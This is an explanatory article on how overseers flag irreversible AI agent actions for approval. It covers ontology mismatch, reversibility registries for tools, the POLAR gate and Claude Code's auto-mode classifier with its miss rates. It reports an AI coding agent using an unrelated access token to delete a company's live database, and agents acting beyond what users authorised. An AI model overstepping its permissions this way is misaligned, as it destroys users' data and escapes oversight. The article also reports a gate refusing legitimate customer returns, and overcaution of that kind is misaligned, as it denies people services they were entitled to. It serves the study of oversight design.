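# Ontology mismatch between overseer-written irreversibility criteria and an agent's world model

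## Flagging criteria, world models and the map between them

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or placing orders. Most agents now run on a large language model. The people who deploy them usually want to approve some actions but not all, so a common arrangement lets the agent act alone on most matters but requires it to stop and ask before it does anything irreversible. The overseer is the person or body that sets this requirement and answers when the agent asks. A flagging criterion is a fixed rule, written in advance, that determines which actions the agent must submit for approval.

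Overseers write their criteria in human terms, such as "deleting files" or "sending money". The agent plans with concepts it acquired in training, which may not match the overseer's. An ontology mismatch occurs when a concept on one side has no exact counterpart on the other. An action that the overseer meant to catch can then go unflagged.

An action is irreversible if nobody can afterwards restore some earlier state by the means available. People can disagree about which means are available and which earlier states count. A forensic laboratory may be able to recover a lost file that an office worker cannot. And every action ends at least the state in which it had not yet happened, so somebody has to decide which states need to be restorable.

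### Why overseers write fixed lists

Published lists of irreversible actions are short and similar. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives three examples that should wait for human approval: permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, gives nearly the same list but adds overwriting data.

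Overseers single out these actions because an agent cannot undo them by sending another message. A chatbot can correct a misstatement in its next message, but an agent with access to tools may have changed the world by then. As *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out, an early irreversible step also limits which corrections remain open at every later step. Requiring human approval for every action would avoid the problem but demand too much of reviewers. IMDA warns that people who must watch an agent continuously tire of the alerts and start to trust the machine by default.

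A list fixed in advance is valuable because it does not depend on the agent's judgement. An agent that decides for itself which actions are serious enough to flag may be mistaken, or an attacker may have manipulated it through text on a web page. For higher-risk actions, IMDA therefore recommends system-level controls that run on predefined logic, such as removing the agent's access to a tool, over prompt instructions not to use it. Such instructions vary from user to user, and an agent may bypass or "forget" them. An overseer can also read a fixed list, test it, and show it to an auditor.

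Using the list requires some way to tell whether each proposed action falls under it. Blocking a tool by name is easy, but "deleting files" describes a result that many different commands can produce. IMDA acknowledges that where fixed rules cannot capture a risk well, a safeguard that itself uses a model may work best. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a Microsoft research system in which agents browse the web and handle files, uses this approach. A language model receives the proposed action and a fixed set of written examples of what needs approval, then judges whether they cover the action and answers yes or no.

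### The map from the agent's states to the overseer's

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and states in which a person or an agent represents the world. The two are close enough that de Blanc (2011) used the words interchangeably in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. That paper considers an agent that replaces its ontology with a better one and finds that its goal, written in the old terms, is no longer well defined. A flagging criterion can have the same problem even if the agent never changes its ontology, because the overseer may have written the criterion in terms the agent never used.

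Much of any world model consists of latent variables, which are inferred rather than observed. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how human values attach to things in the world, gives trees, rocks and cars as examples. We observe the light that reaches our eyes and infer the tree. Whether a file is recoverable is also a latent variable. The agent observes a success message, the overseer observes a folder listing, and each infers from that whether the file can be recovered.

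Some notation makes the difficulty exact. Let H be the set of states that the overseer can describe, where a state includes what the agent is about to do and what will follow. A criterion is a function F on H, with F(h) = 1 if the agent must ask and F(h) = 0 if it may go ahead. Let Z be the set of the agent's internal states, so that z stands for the situation, the planned action and the predicted result as the agent represents them. F cannot take z as its input, because z does not belong to H; in a neural network, z is a long row of numbers. The missing piece is a translation map φ, a function from Z to H. With φ in hand the flag is

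F(φ(z)),

which means: put the agent's state into the overseer's terms, then apply the rule.

φ does not have to be right about everything. Let h be the description that the overseer would give with full knowledge of the case. The flag is correct whenever F(φ(z)) = F(h), so a φ that confuses two folders does no harm if the rule treats both alike. An error matters only where it crosses the line that F draws. The dangerous crossing is F(h) = 1 with F(φ(z)) = 0, where the agent should ask and does not; the share of such misses among all the actions that should have raised a flag is the false negative rate.

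Two research problems deal with φ under other names. One is ontology identification, the problem of tying a goal or criterion to the right things in a world model whose form is unknown in advance. The tutorial *Ontology identification* uses the example of an imaginary agent built to make as much diamond as possible. It divides the problem into finding a concept in an unfamiliar world model and specifying what the concept refers to when the world itself may differ from what we expect.

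Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including what its overseer cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a story about a guarded vault. *ARC's first technical report*, from their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

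A φ can be quite simple, though everyday criteria are harder to map. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the human's model records an object's broad location (in the building, in a robber's pack, out of the country), and the machine's model records what is at each point in space. φ searches the points for the object and returns its broad location.

### Deleting files

Take the criterion "deleting files" and an agent that looks after a company's cloud storage.

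When the agent saves this month's report under the name of last month's, the folder looks the same, but the old contents are gone. The public draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the US standards agency's handbook on wiping storage, treats overwriting as a way to eliminate data. It typically defeats recovery even in a laboratory, although flash drives can keep old data in spare cells that the user cannot reach. The overseer's concept covers this case if a file is its contents, but not if a file is a name in a folder. Partnership on AI settled the matter by adding a word to its list. By contrast, the instructions in *Magentic-UI* exempt a coding agent that is "creating or opening files", even though opening an existing file in the ordinary write mode empties it in many programming languages.

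Suppose that the agent does use the delete command. According to Google Cloud's *Soft delete* documentation, the user can restore a deleted object for a set period, seven days by default, after which the service removes it permanently. Overwritten objects get the same protection. The command is therefore reversible, and the irreversible event comes a week later, when the agent does nothing. People would not ordinarily describe that event as the agent deleting the file again. If an overseer approves the command because it is reversible, they will have no later chance to object unless the criterion also covers letting the recovery period expire.

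Stored data is often encrypted, and losing the key makes it unreadable even though every file stays in place. NIST recognises destroying the key as a way to sanitise a device, called "cryptographic erase", which usually takes a fraction of a second and leaves the encrypted data untouched. Amazon's cloud service AWS warns that deleting a key makes the data encrypted under it unrecoverable, and imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days in which the customer can cancel. AWS keeps no record of how much data was encrypted under a given key, so to work out φ for this action, an agent would have to reconstruct the key's past use from other sources. The agent also can't rely on the wording of a command to tell whether it is reversible. If the customer imported the key material, deleting that material is reversible because the customer can import it again, but deleting the key is not.

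If someone explained this to them, most overseers would probably say they had meant to include it, although their concept of deletion had not covered it before the explanation.

### Sending money

With "sending money", the difficulty is less the machinery than what counts as a loss. Suppose a purchasing agent signs a two-year supply contract. No money moves that day. The criterion will stop each later payment for approval, but by then refusing one puts the company in breach of contract. The irreversible step was the signature. IMDA's risk table recognises this, giving a contract or sale as its example of a change that is hard to reverse because it creates obligations. Its examples of irreversible actions nonetheless name payments, so a contract would have to come under a different heading, actions that may trigger liability. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether signing counts as sending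 money, since an accountant would record a commitment where a cashier would record nothing.

An option is the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price until a fixed date. Say the company holds an option to buy a plot of land for 100,000 dollars, and the land is now worth 120,000. If the agent exercises the option, it sends 100,000 dollars, and the criterion requires it to stop and ask. If it lets the option expire, it sends nothing and is not flagged, even though the company loses 20,000 dollars that it cannot recover. The criterion could even cause this loss, if the overseer is slow to answer and the date passes. The overseer's concept clearly does not cover this case, and adding "or letting anything expire" would not be an easy fix, because an agent is always letting many opportunities pass, most of them rightly.

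### How translation fails

The worst case for φ is a concept with no counterpart in the agent's model. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a person who cares whether ghosts are happy, when an accurate model of the world contains no ghosts. Sound concepts can also lack a counterpart. An agent that works on a database may model tables and rows but not files, so a rule about files matches nothing when the agent drops a table. Christiano and colleagues imagine a more radical case, an AI that forecasts society from principles that never refer to individual people. In such cases φ(z) is undefined, or someone has to construct it from parts not meant for that purpose.

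More often, the agent's world model does have a counterpart to the overseer's concept, but their boundaries differ. One of the overseer's concepts may correspond to several of the agent's, as when "deleted" splits into hidden but restorable, expired, overwritten and unreadable. *Ontology identification* gives the example of an agent whose goal mentions carbon atoms. The agent discovers that atoms have nuclei, and that carbon-12 and carbon-14 both have six protons but different numbers of neutrons. The original goal doesn't settle whether carbon-14 still counts as carbon, and the tutorial argues that redrawing a category in this way involves an implicit judgment about what matters. Likewise, anyone who decides that an unreadable file counts as deleted is making a policy decision.

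Several concepts can also merge into one. If an agent's model tracks only the balance of an account, a payment and an equal fall in the value of its investments lead to the same state z. The overseer would flag the payment and not the fall, but φ can't separate them because it gives only one answer for each z. When a concept splits, someone can still decide which of the new concepts to flag, but after a merge the model lacks the information needed to tell the cases apart. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents (2016)*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, treats such changes in level of detail as one broad category of ontology identification, a term it uses for many problems of varying difficulty.

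The remaining failure leaves no visible gap in φ. Suppose engineers train φ on the overseer's verdicts. They show the overseer the folder before and after each action, the overseer marks whether a file was lost, and φ learns to predict the mark. This works for ordinary deletions, but if an action destroys a decryption key, the folder looks untouched and the overseer marks "nothing lost". φ may therefore learn to predict what the overseer would believe rather than whether a file was actually lost. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter (the part of a system that answers questions) a direct translator if it answers from the model's own knowledge of the world, and a human simulator if it answers with what a human who saw the same evidence would believe. Training cannot separate the two on cases the human judges correctly, because their answers are identical, and it favours the simulator on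 cases the human gets wrong.

### Failures that look similar

An event leads to a question for the overseer in four steps: the agent represents the situation as z, φ translates z into the overseer's terms, F returns a verdict, and the agent acts on it. An error at any step can cause a missed flag, but only an error in φ is a translation failure.

The agent may have its facts wrong. Suppose the criterion is "permanently deleting data", and the agent turns on Google Cloud's soft delete and immediately deletes an object, expecting to be able to restore it for a week. Google Cloud notes that the setting can take up to 30 seconds to take effect, and that objects deleted in that window may be permanently lost. φ faithfully translated the agent's false belief that the object was restorable, so better information would have prevented the loss. *Designing for Doubt* describes how such errors grow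 when an agent makes an unverified assumption at the second step of a task and builds every later step on it.

A criterion can also be badly drawn in the overseer's own terms. The expiring option is an example, since a flawless φ would correctly indicate that no money was sent. The overseer can fix this by rewriting F, without knowing anything about the agent's internals. But it is not always clear whether the criterion or the translation is at fault. With the encryption key, it depends on what the overseer meant by "deleting". If the word meant removing a file from its folder, φ was right and F was too narrow; if it meant making the contents unusable, φ was wrong. Often the overseer meant neither, because the case had never come up.

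Finally, an agent can have the right concept, apply it correctly and go ahead anyway. IMDA classes this as an unauthorised action, a category that includes acting without the approval that an instruction or policy requires and is separate from erroneous actions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) looks for acts that the user did not authorise, either beforehand or at the time, especially irreversible or outward-facing ones such as publishing and deploying. In a case that it rates severe, a developer asks how one would release a new version of a command-line tool, and the agent takes the question as a cue to act. Nothing suggests that the agent misunderstood what a release is. A better φ would not have helped, because the agent lacked only permission.

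## Tool registries that label each call by whether it can be undone

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. Crane, the company's founder, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, a programming tool called Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that PocketOS had created to manage web domains. It used the token to send Railway a single command, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID, and the deletion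 took nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what it represented at the time, though this one fits the task it was working on. The volume held the live data. Crane says it also held the volume's backups, so those were deleted too, and the company's newest remaining copy was three months old. Farrant (2026) reports in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

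Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway's staff then restored the data within 30 minutes of the chief executive reaching Crane. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's explanation that the company keeps extra "disaster backups" at another site and that the command had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Yet when another customer deleted the wrong volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the command "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period". Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but Railway extended that delay to the command only after the PocketOS incident. Railway's staff could therefore reverse a deletion that PocketOS could not reverse alone.

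The agent's written instructions that day forbade destructive or irreversible commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, so read literally, the rule did not apply, although the agent later listed this rule among those it had broken. A broader rule against destroying live data might not have helped either, if the agent believed it was deleting test data.

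Labeling the command avoids both problems. Somebody marks `volumeDelete` as irreversible in advance, and a program stops every call with that mark, whatever the agent believes about the volume. In the notation F(φ(z)), the check no longer depends on the agent's state z. Instead, a person does the translation beforehand by writing a table that maps a call's name and arguments to a class in the overseer's terms.

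### Hints from the makers of tools

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to AI applications. A post from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four hints that a server can attach to each tool, indicating whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only additive, whether a call is safe to repeat, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. An application can run read-only tools without asking and show a warning before destructive ones. If a server gives no hints, the application should assume the riskier case for each.

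The server's author writes the hints, and nothing ensures that they are true. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page of documentation for programmers, therefore warns applications never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. Many servers provide no hints, and applications differ in how strictly they treat unlabeled tools as destructive.

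Even when they are accurate, the four hints don't show the overseer whether anyone can undo a change, how difficult that would be, or how long it would remain possible. Posting a message adds something and destroys nothing, but the sender can't make readers forget it. Emptying a database table is destructive, but does little harm if somebody has a current copy.

### Five classes of reversibility

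In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose Reversibility Classes, a scale for rating whether a tool call can be undone. They pair it with a registry that assigns a class to each of several hundred MCP tools.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Whoever acted can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
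| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone |

R1 requires exact restoration, which is possible only under three conditions. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the call. Whoever acted must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A log of every change might satisfy only the first condition. Disclosure fails the third regardless of backups, so sending content to outsiders is R4 even when the sender can delete the message.

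The PocketOS deletion shows how much the label depends on the second condition. By the employee's description in the support thread, `volumeDelete` belongs in R4. Railway's staff turned out to be able to recover the data, which puts it in R3 because the customer needed help from outside the company. It would probably stay in R3 even with the new 48-hour delay, which lets the customer reverse the deletion unaided and might otherwise suggest R1. The scheme puts changes to a system's availability in R3 as a matter of policy, and that probably covers deleting the storage under a running service.

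To classify a call, the software first looks up the tool's base class, which reflects the broadest effect the tool can have. Rules about the arguments can then lower the class for narrow, well-defined uses. The first matching rule applies, and a missing or unexpected argument leaves the base class in place. Waghmare and Sufi warn against rules that only check for the absence of dangerous words. A database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can still call a function that writes. The software assigns R4 to any tool that it does not recognise and has no trusted hints for. The default gate asks for approval from R2 upwards and leaves R0 and R1 to the application's existing permissions.

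An overseer can also make an action more reversible and relabel it. If the deployment copies a private file before each edit and can restore it, the edit can count as R1, but a copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure. The software must confirm that the copy exists before it allows the edit, and otherwise apply the stricter class.

The default for unknown calls matters a good deal. The PocketOS agent sent the `volumeDelete` command to Railway with curl, a general program for making web requests, so a registry entry for Railway's deletion tool would have matched nothing. Putting all command-line calls in a cautious class would have stopped the deletion, but also every harmless command the agent typed. Some products have a language model judge such commands, which gives up the advantage of a table that anyone can read.

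### Disagreement before any translation

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI assistance and put 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4 and 88 in the three classes between them. They then checked these labels against two other sets of judgments.

The software converts MCP hints to classes by a simple scheme. Read-only tools become R0. Any other tool that deals with the outside world becomes R4, and the rest become R3 if destructive and R1 if not. The researchers could verify comparable hints for 481 tools, and 118 of these got a different class from the one in the registry. The class based on hints was stricter for 85 of them and laxer for 33.

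Many of these differences would not change what the agent has to submit for approval, because both classes fall on the same side of the approval line. Of the 61 tools for which the difference would matter, 41 would need approval only under the hints and 20 only under the registry. Ten of those 20 have a read-only hint but are classed as R4 in the registry. Waghmare and Sufi decline to call these misses, because the registry's labels are drafts too. Some of the gap arises because no combination of hints converts to R2, so a server's author cannot use them to indicate that a booking is refundable for a fee.

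The other comparison was with a human reviewer, Sufi, who rated 148 of 150 tools and left two open for lack of evidence. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher and six were lower. The paper heavily qualifies this result because Sufi is a co-author and made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI's proposals in batches, some of which contained errors. The result therefore doesn't measure the registry's accuracy or independent agreement between people.

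The pattern of the mismatches is more informative than the total. Sufi's ratings agreed with 28 of the 34 R0 labels in the sample and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but with only one of the 31 R1 labels. Sufi rated all the other R1 tools higher, which under the default gate means that calls the software would let through now need approval. The reasons included whether to count an outsider who might notice the change, who is supposed to carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for the recovery going wrong, and had little to do with how the tools work. For instance, when an automatic notification accompanies a change, the registry classifies only the change, but a reviewer who counts the notification as a disclosure will choose R4 based on the same facts.

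*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if the compensation would cost too much. That definition moves some of R3 into the irreversible class. How much of it moves depends on what the overseer can afford, so two companies could classify the same tool differently if only one has staff on call.

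These disagreements are about F, the criterion itself, not an agent's world model, and they arise between people who have the same documentation. They also limit what any test of a translation can show, because nobody can calculate a false negative rate without first settling which calls should have been flagged.

### One call, several outcomes

Even if people agreed on the classes, a label would still be wrong whenever the same call has different effects in different circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi ran small experiments to find such cases. They tested each scenario on only two pieces of text and chose the scenarios to probe particular labels, so the results show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

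The registry puts `git_commit`, which saves a new version of a project, in R1. The documented way to undo it is a soft reset, which moves the project's history back one step and leaves the files alone. This worked for ordinary commits. It failed when the commit completed a merge, which joins two lines of work. The history and files came back, but the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress did not. The reset also failed when a colleague had saved another version after the agent's commit, because it removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place.

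The experiments with SQLite, a widely used database program, revealed a subtler problem. The registry puts creating a table in R2, with deleting the table as the remedy. If the table numbers its rows automatically, deleting it leaves behind a small internal table, which supports the choice of R2 over R1. But if somebody else has added a row in the meantime, deleting the table irreversibly destroys that row. The recovery still passes the test of restoring an earlier state, because the database looks exactly as it did before the agent acted. The researchers avoided the loss with a check that blocks the remedy if anything has changed since the agent acted.

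A strict label can be wrong in the same way. Updating rows through the registry's `write_query` tool is labeled R4 because the database commits the change before the tool returns. But when the researchers saved the old values first, they could restore the rows, provided nobody had edited them since.

Closing a browser tab is perhaps the clearest case, since the call looks the same every time. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and reopened them with the browser's own restore function. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in the tested version of Safari. Text in an unsaved rich-text editor was lost in all three, while a page that saved every keystroke lost nothing. The registry has one label, R3, for all these cases, and the reviewer preferred R4. *Revisable by Design* treats a task's reversibility as a structural property,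 fixed by the tools and known before the work begins. The browser results count against that view because the outcome depends on the page in the tab.

Arguments help only if they contain the relevant fact. In the PocketOS case, the argument was a volume's ID, a string of letters and digits that doesn't show whether the volume holds test data or live data. A rule could distinguish the two if somebody had listed the IDs of the live volumes and kept the list up to date.

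### Searching for a way back

A gate can account for some of these circumstances by checking the current state before each call. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents such a gate for customer-service agents. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches for a sequence of calls that would undo the change, scores that sequence and blocks the call if the score is too low.

The search relies on two sets of facts. The first is an ontology of actions, which a human curator writes for each business domain. It describes how every tool that changes something relates to the tools that might reverse it. The second is a description of the current state, which POLAR rebuilds at every turn from the database and the record of previous calls. The search does not use the agent's beliefs about the state.

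The curator has five relations to choose from. Each carries a weight w between 0 and 1 for the curator's confidence in the entry.

| Relation | Meaning | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly undoes this one | w |
| T2 | The tool can undo its own effect while some condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool partly makes up for this one, at a named loss | w × (1 − loss) |
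| T4 | The tool uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| T5 | The effect leaves the system, as an email does | 0 |

The score of a whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

φ_POLAR(π) = min φ(u), taken over all steps u in the sequence π.

(This φ is a score, unrelated to the translation map.) POLAR allows the call if the result is at least 0.80.

Suppose an airline agent plans to change the baggage on a booking and then move the passenger to another flight. The weights here are assumed. The baggage change falls under T2. Its condition holds and w = 0.99, so the step scores 0.99. The flight change falls under T3, because the passenger can move back but must pay a difference in price. With w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the step scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The total is the lowest step score, 0.855, and POLAR approves the plan. If the curator had put the loss at 0.20, the flight change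 would have scored 0.76 and POLAR would have refused. If the plan had also included emailing a certificate to the passenger, that step alone would have reduced the total to zero.

The formula multiplies the share of an action's effect that can be undone by the curator's confidence in the entry, though an overseer might prefer to keep the two separate. An action with a certain loss of 0.20 scores 0.80 and passes, while an action that another tool would undo completely fails if the curator is only 0.79 confident of the entry. The curator sets both numbers by judgment, so the disagreements about R1 and R2 recur as disagreements about which values to assign.

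Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on a benchmark of simulated customer service, using 18 combinations of six language models and three kinds of business. They attempted 150 runs for each combination, with and without the gate. The average task score was higher with the gate in eight of the 18. In the airline setting, the four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones got worse.

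In retail, five of the six models did worse. The score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. With that model, POLAR blocked 150 attempts to return delivered goods and 103 attempts to exchange them, each time because the ontology recorded an effect outside the system. Customers often want these services. A shop might call a return compensable, since the customer sends back the goods and gets a refund, but once the curator had chosen T5, no condition in the database could change the verdict. An overseer would probably prefer the agent to ask rather than refuse. POLAR has a setting for asking, but the surviving records do not support a comparison, so the verified results cover only refusal.

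The airline gains may not come from the ontology. To find out which relations mattered, Kang and colleagues reran the test on one small model, Qwen3-8B, with parts of the ontology switched off. One version used only T1. The airline ontology contains no T1 entries, so POLAR could find no way to undo any change and refused nearly everything. That version gained 0.087 over its baseline, against 0.080 for the full ontology. Each version had its own baseline run and the margins of error overlap, so these results don't show that either is better. The most likely explanation is that a weak agent makes many wrong bookings and scores better when something stops it from booking. The benchmark does not measure harm prevented, so it is unclear whether the hand-written relations catch dangerous calls while blocking fewer safe ones than blanket refusal would.

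### Effects of several calls together

POLAR's minimum rule assumes that a plan is as reversible as its least reversible step. Suppose an agent deletes a backup and then the original. Either deletion alone is reversible, because the other copy can replace what was lost, but the two together destroy the data. A fixed label on the delete command can't reflect this, since neither call is dangerous until the other has happened. POLAR does better if the agent proposes the calls in separate turns, because it rebuilds the state in between and can detect that the backup is gone. If both calls arrive in one plan, the tested version checks its conditions against the state before the plan begins, so it could approve them. Learned measures of reversibility instead compare the states an agent can still reach before and after it acts.

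Disclosure can build up over several calls in a similar way. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a tool that searches a user's email, which is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. It becomes dangerous when the same session also includes text from a stranger and a tool that can send messages. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the text, and the agent may read private mail and forward it. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, so a tool's author cannot know which others will be present.

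Waghmare and Sufi respond with a guard that tracks the session. Once the agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. The class then depends on what the agent has already done as well as on the call's name and arguments. The maintainers of MCP are considering a similar step. A working group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, has on its agenda whether servers should work out some hints when a call is made instead of declaring them in advance.

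## Claude Code's auto mode: written criteria applied by a language model

A registry covers only the calls somebody listed in advance, and the PocketOS agent deleted its volume with a general program for making web requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also does much of its work through general programs. It types commands into a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer, and nobody could list every command it might type. Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a different approach, in which the criteria are ordinary sentences and a second language model decides whether each command falls under them. The approach relies on the model having learned from human writing what "irreversible loss" means and which commands cause it, rather than on a written-out translation map φ.

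Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests. Many stop reading them closely, and some turn them off. In incidents that Anthropic logged internally, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work in Git) from a shared server, and another tried to change the structure of a live database.

### How auto mode reaches a verdict

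Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and commands the user has approved in advance. Claude Code ignores advance approvals that would let the agent run any code, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. The second tier allows edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that the user can review them in version control. That works only if someone has saved earlier versions of those files there.

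Everything else goes to the third tier, the classifier. This includes shell commands, requests to websites, tools from outside providers and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the March version, and it works in two stages. In the first, it outputs one word, yes to block or no to allow, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it answers no, the action goes ahead. If it answers yes, it receives the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

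Users can edit the part of the criteria that lists what they trust (by default, only the project's own repository), more than twenty rules about what to block, and a few exceptions. Anthropic sorts the block rules into four groups. The first covers destroying data or sending it outside, for example by deleting cloud storage in bulk or by a force-push, which overwrites a project's saved history on a shared server. The second covers weakening security, such as turning off logging. The third covers acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and includes hunting for usable access tokens. The fourth covers bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Only the first group mentions irreversible loss, but the others cover many actions that lead to it. The PocketOS deletion would probably have matched several rules, since the agent used a token from an unrelated file to delete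 live storage.

The fixed part of the criteria requires the classifier to judge a command by what it will do, whatever it looks like. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the classifier must evaluate the script. It must treat joined commands as one action. If a Python program assembles a shell command from pieces, the classifier must work out the finished command.

The fixed part also contains rules about consent. An action that matches a block rule may still go ahead if the user asked for it, but a request for something related is not enough. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. The criterion therefore combines two judgments. Leaving the listed exceptions aside, let D = 1 if the action matches a block rule and C = 1 if the user has consented to that action. Then

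F = D × (1 − C),

and the classifier can miss an action either by failing to recognise the danger or by finding consent where the user gave none.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's own comments so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the data is only for testing. It also removes the results of the calls, mainly because they may contain instructions that an attacker has planted. When Anthropic tried including the comments and results, the classifier performed worse on dangerous actions. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it had no evidence of consent.

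After a block, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent and tells it to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. It asks the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### Misses that turn on consent

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 calls) | Overeager actions let through (52 actions) |
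|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The false positive rate is low enough that most users would rarely notice a mistaken block. The false negative rate is much less certain because it is based on 52 actions. A rate of 17% means about nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample could not include an action whose danger nobody noticed. The test therefore measures how well the classifier's decisions match people's judgments about harms they recognise. It would not reveal a kind of destruction that both people and the classifier miss.

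In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the force-push or deletion as dangerous (D) but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to (C). One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project. The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push that the user had never mentioned. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

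The results for the two stages fit this explanation. The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so the rise in misses from 6.6% to 17% comes entirely from dangerous actions that the quick first stage had caught. The second stage's step-by-step reasoning probably gives the model more chances to find something in the conversation that resembles permission.

Consent is also one of the overseer's concepts, and it may be harder to translate into the agent's world model than destruction. An agent can use Git's documentation to work out whether a force-push destroys history. But whether "clean up the PR" covers a force-push depends on what the user had in mind, and the user may not have thought about force-pushing at all.

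### Paid testers and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

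The classifier caught 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers caught six that the classifier allowed. Both let through the remaining 110. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers' low figure reflects their attention more than their understanding of what the commands do. In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but when it shows them a plan, they reject 39%. The study also used only clearly dangerous commands, which are the easiest to match to a written criterion, so it is weak evidence about borderline cases. It shows that a classifier can screen commands better than a tired reviewer, but a careful reviewer might do better than either.

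Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

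Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Claude Code, commissioned the study, and published the findings to explain why it was making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, and it promotes the feature as a way to leave its newer models running for hours. It still advises people, as it did in March, to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

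According to the August post, the classifier now also receives the repository's current status before commands like `git reset --hard`, which returns a project's files to a saved version and discards any changes made since. The command may destroy a day's work or lose nothing, depending on whether there are unsaved changes, but its text is the same either way. For a similar reason, the classifier checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private.

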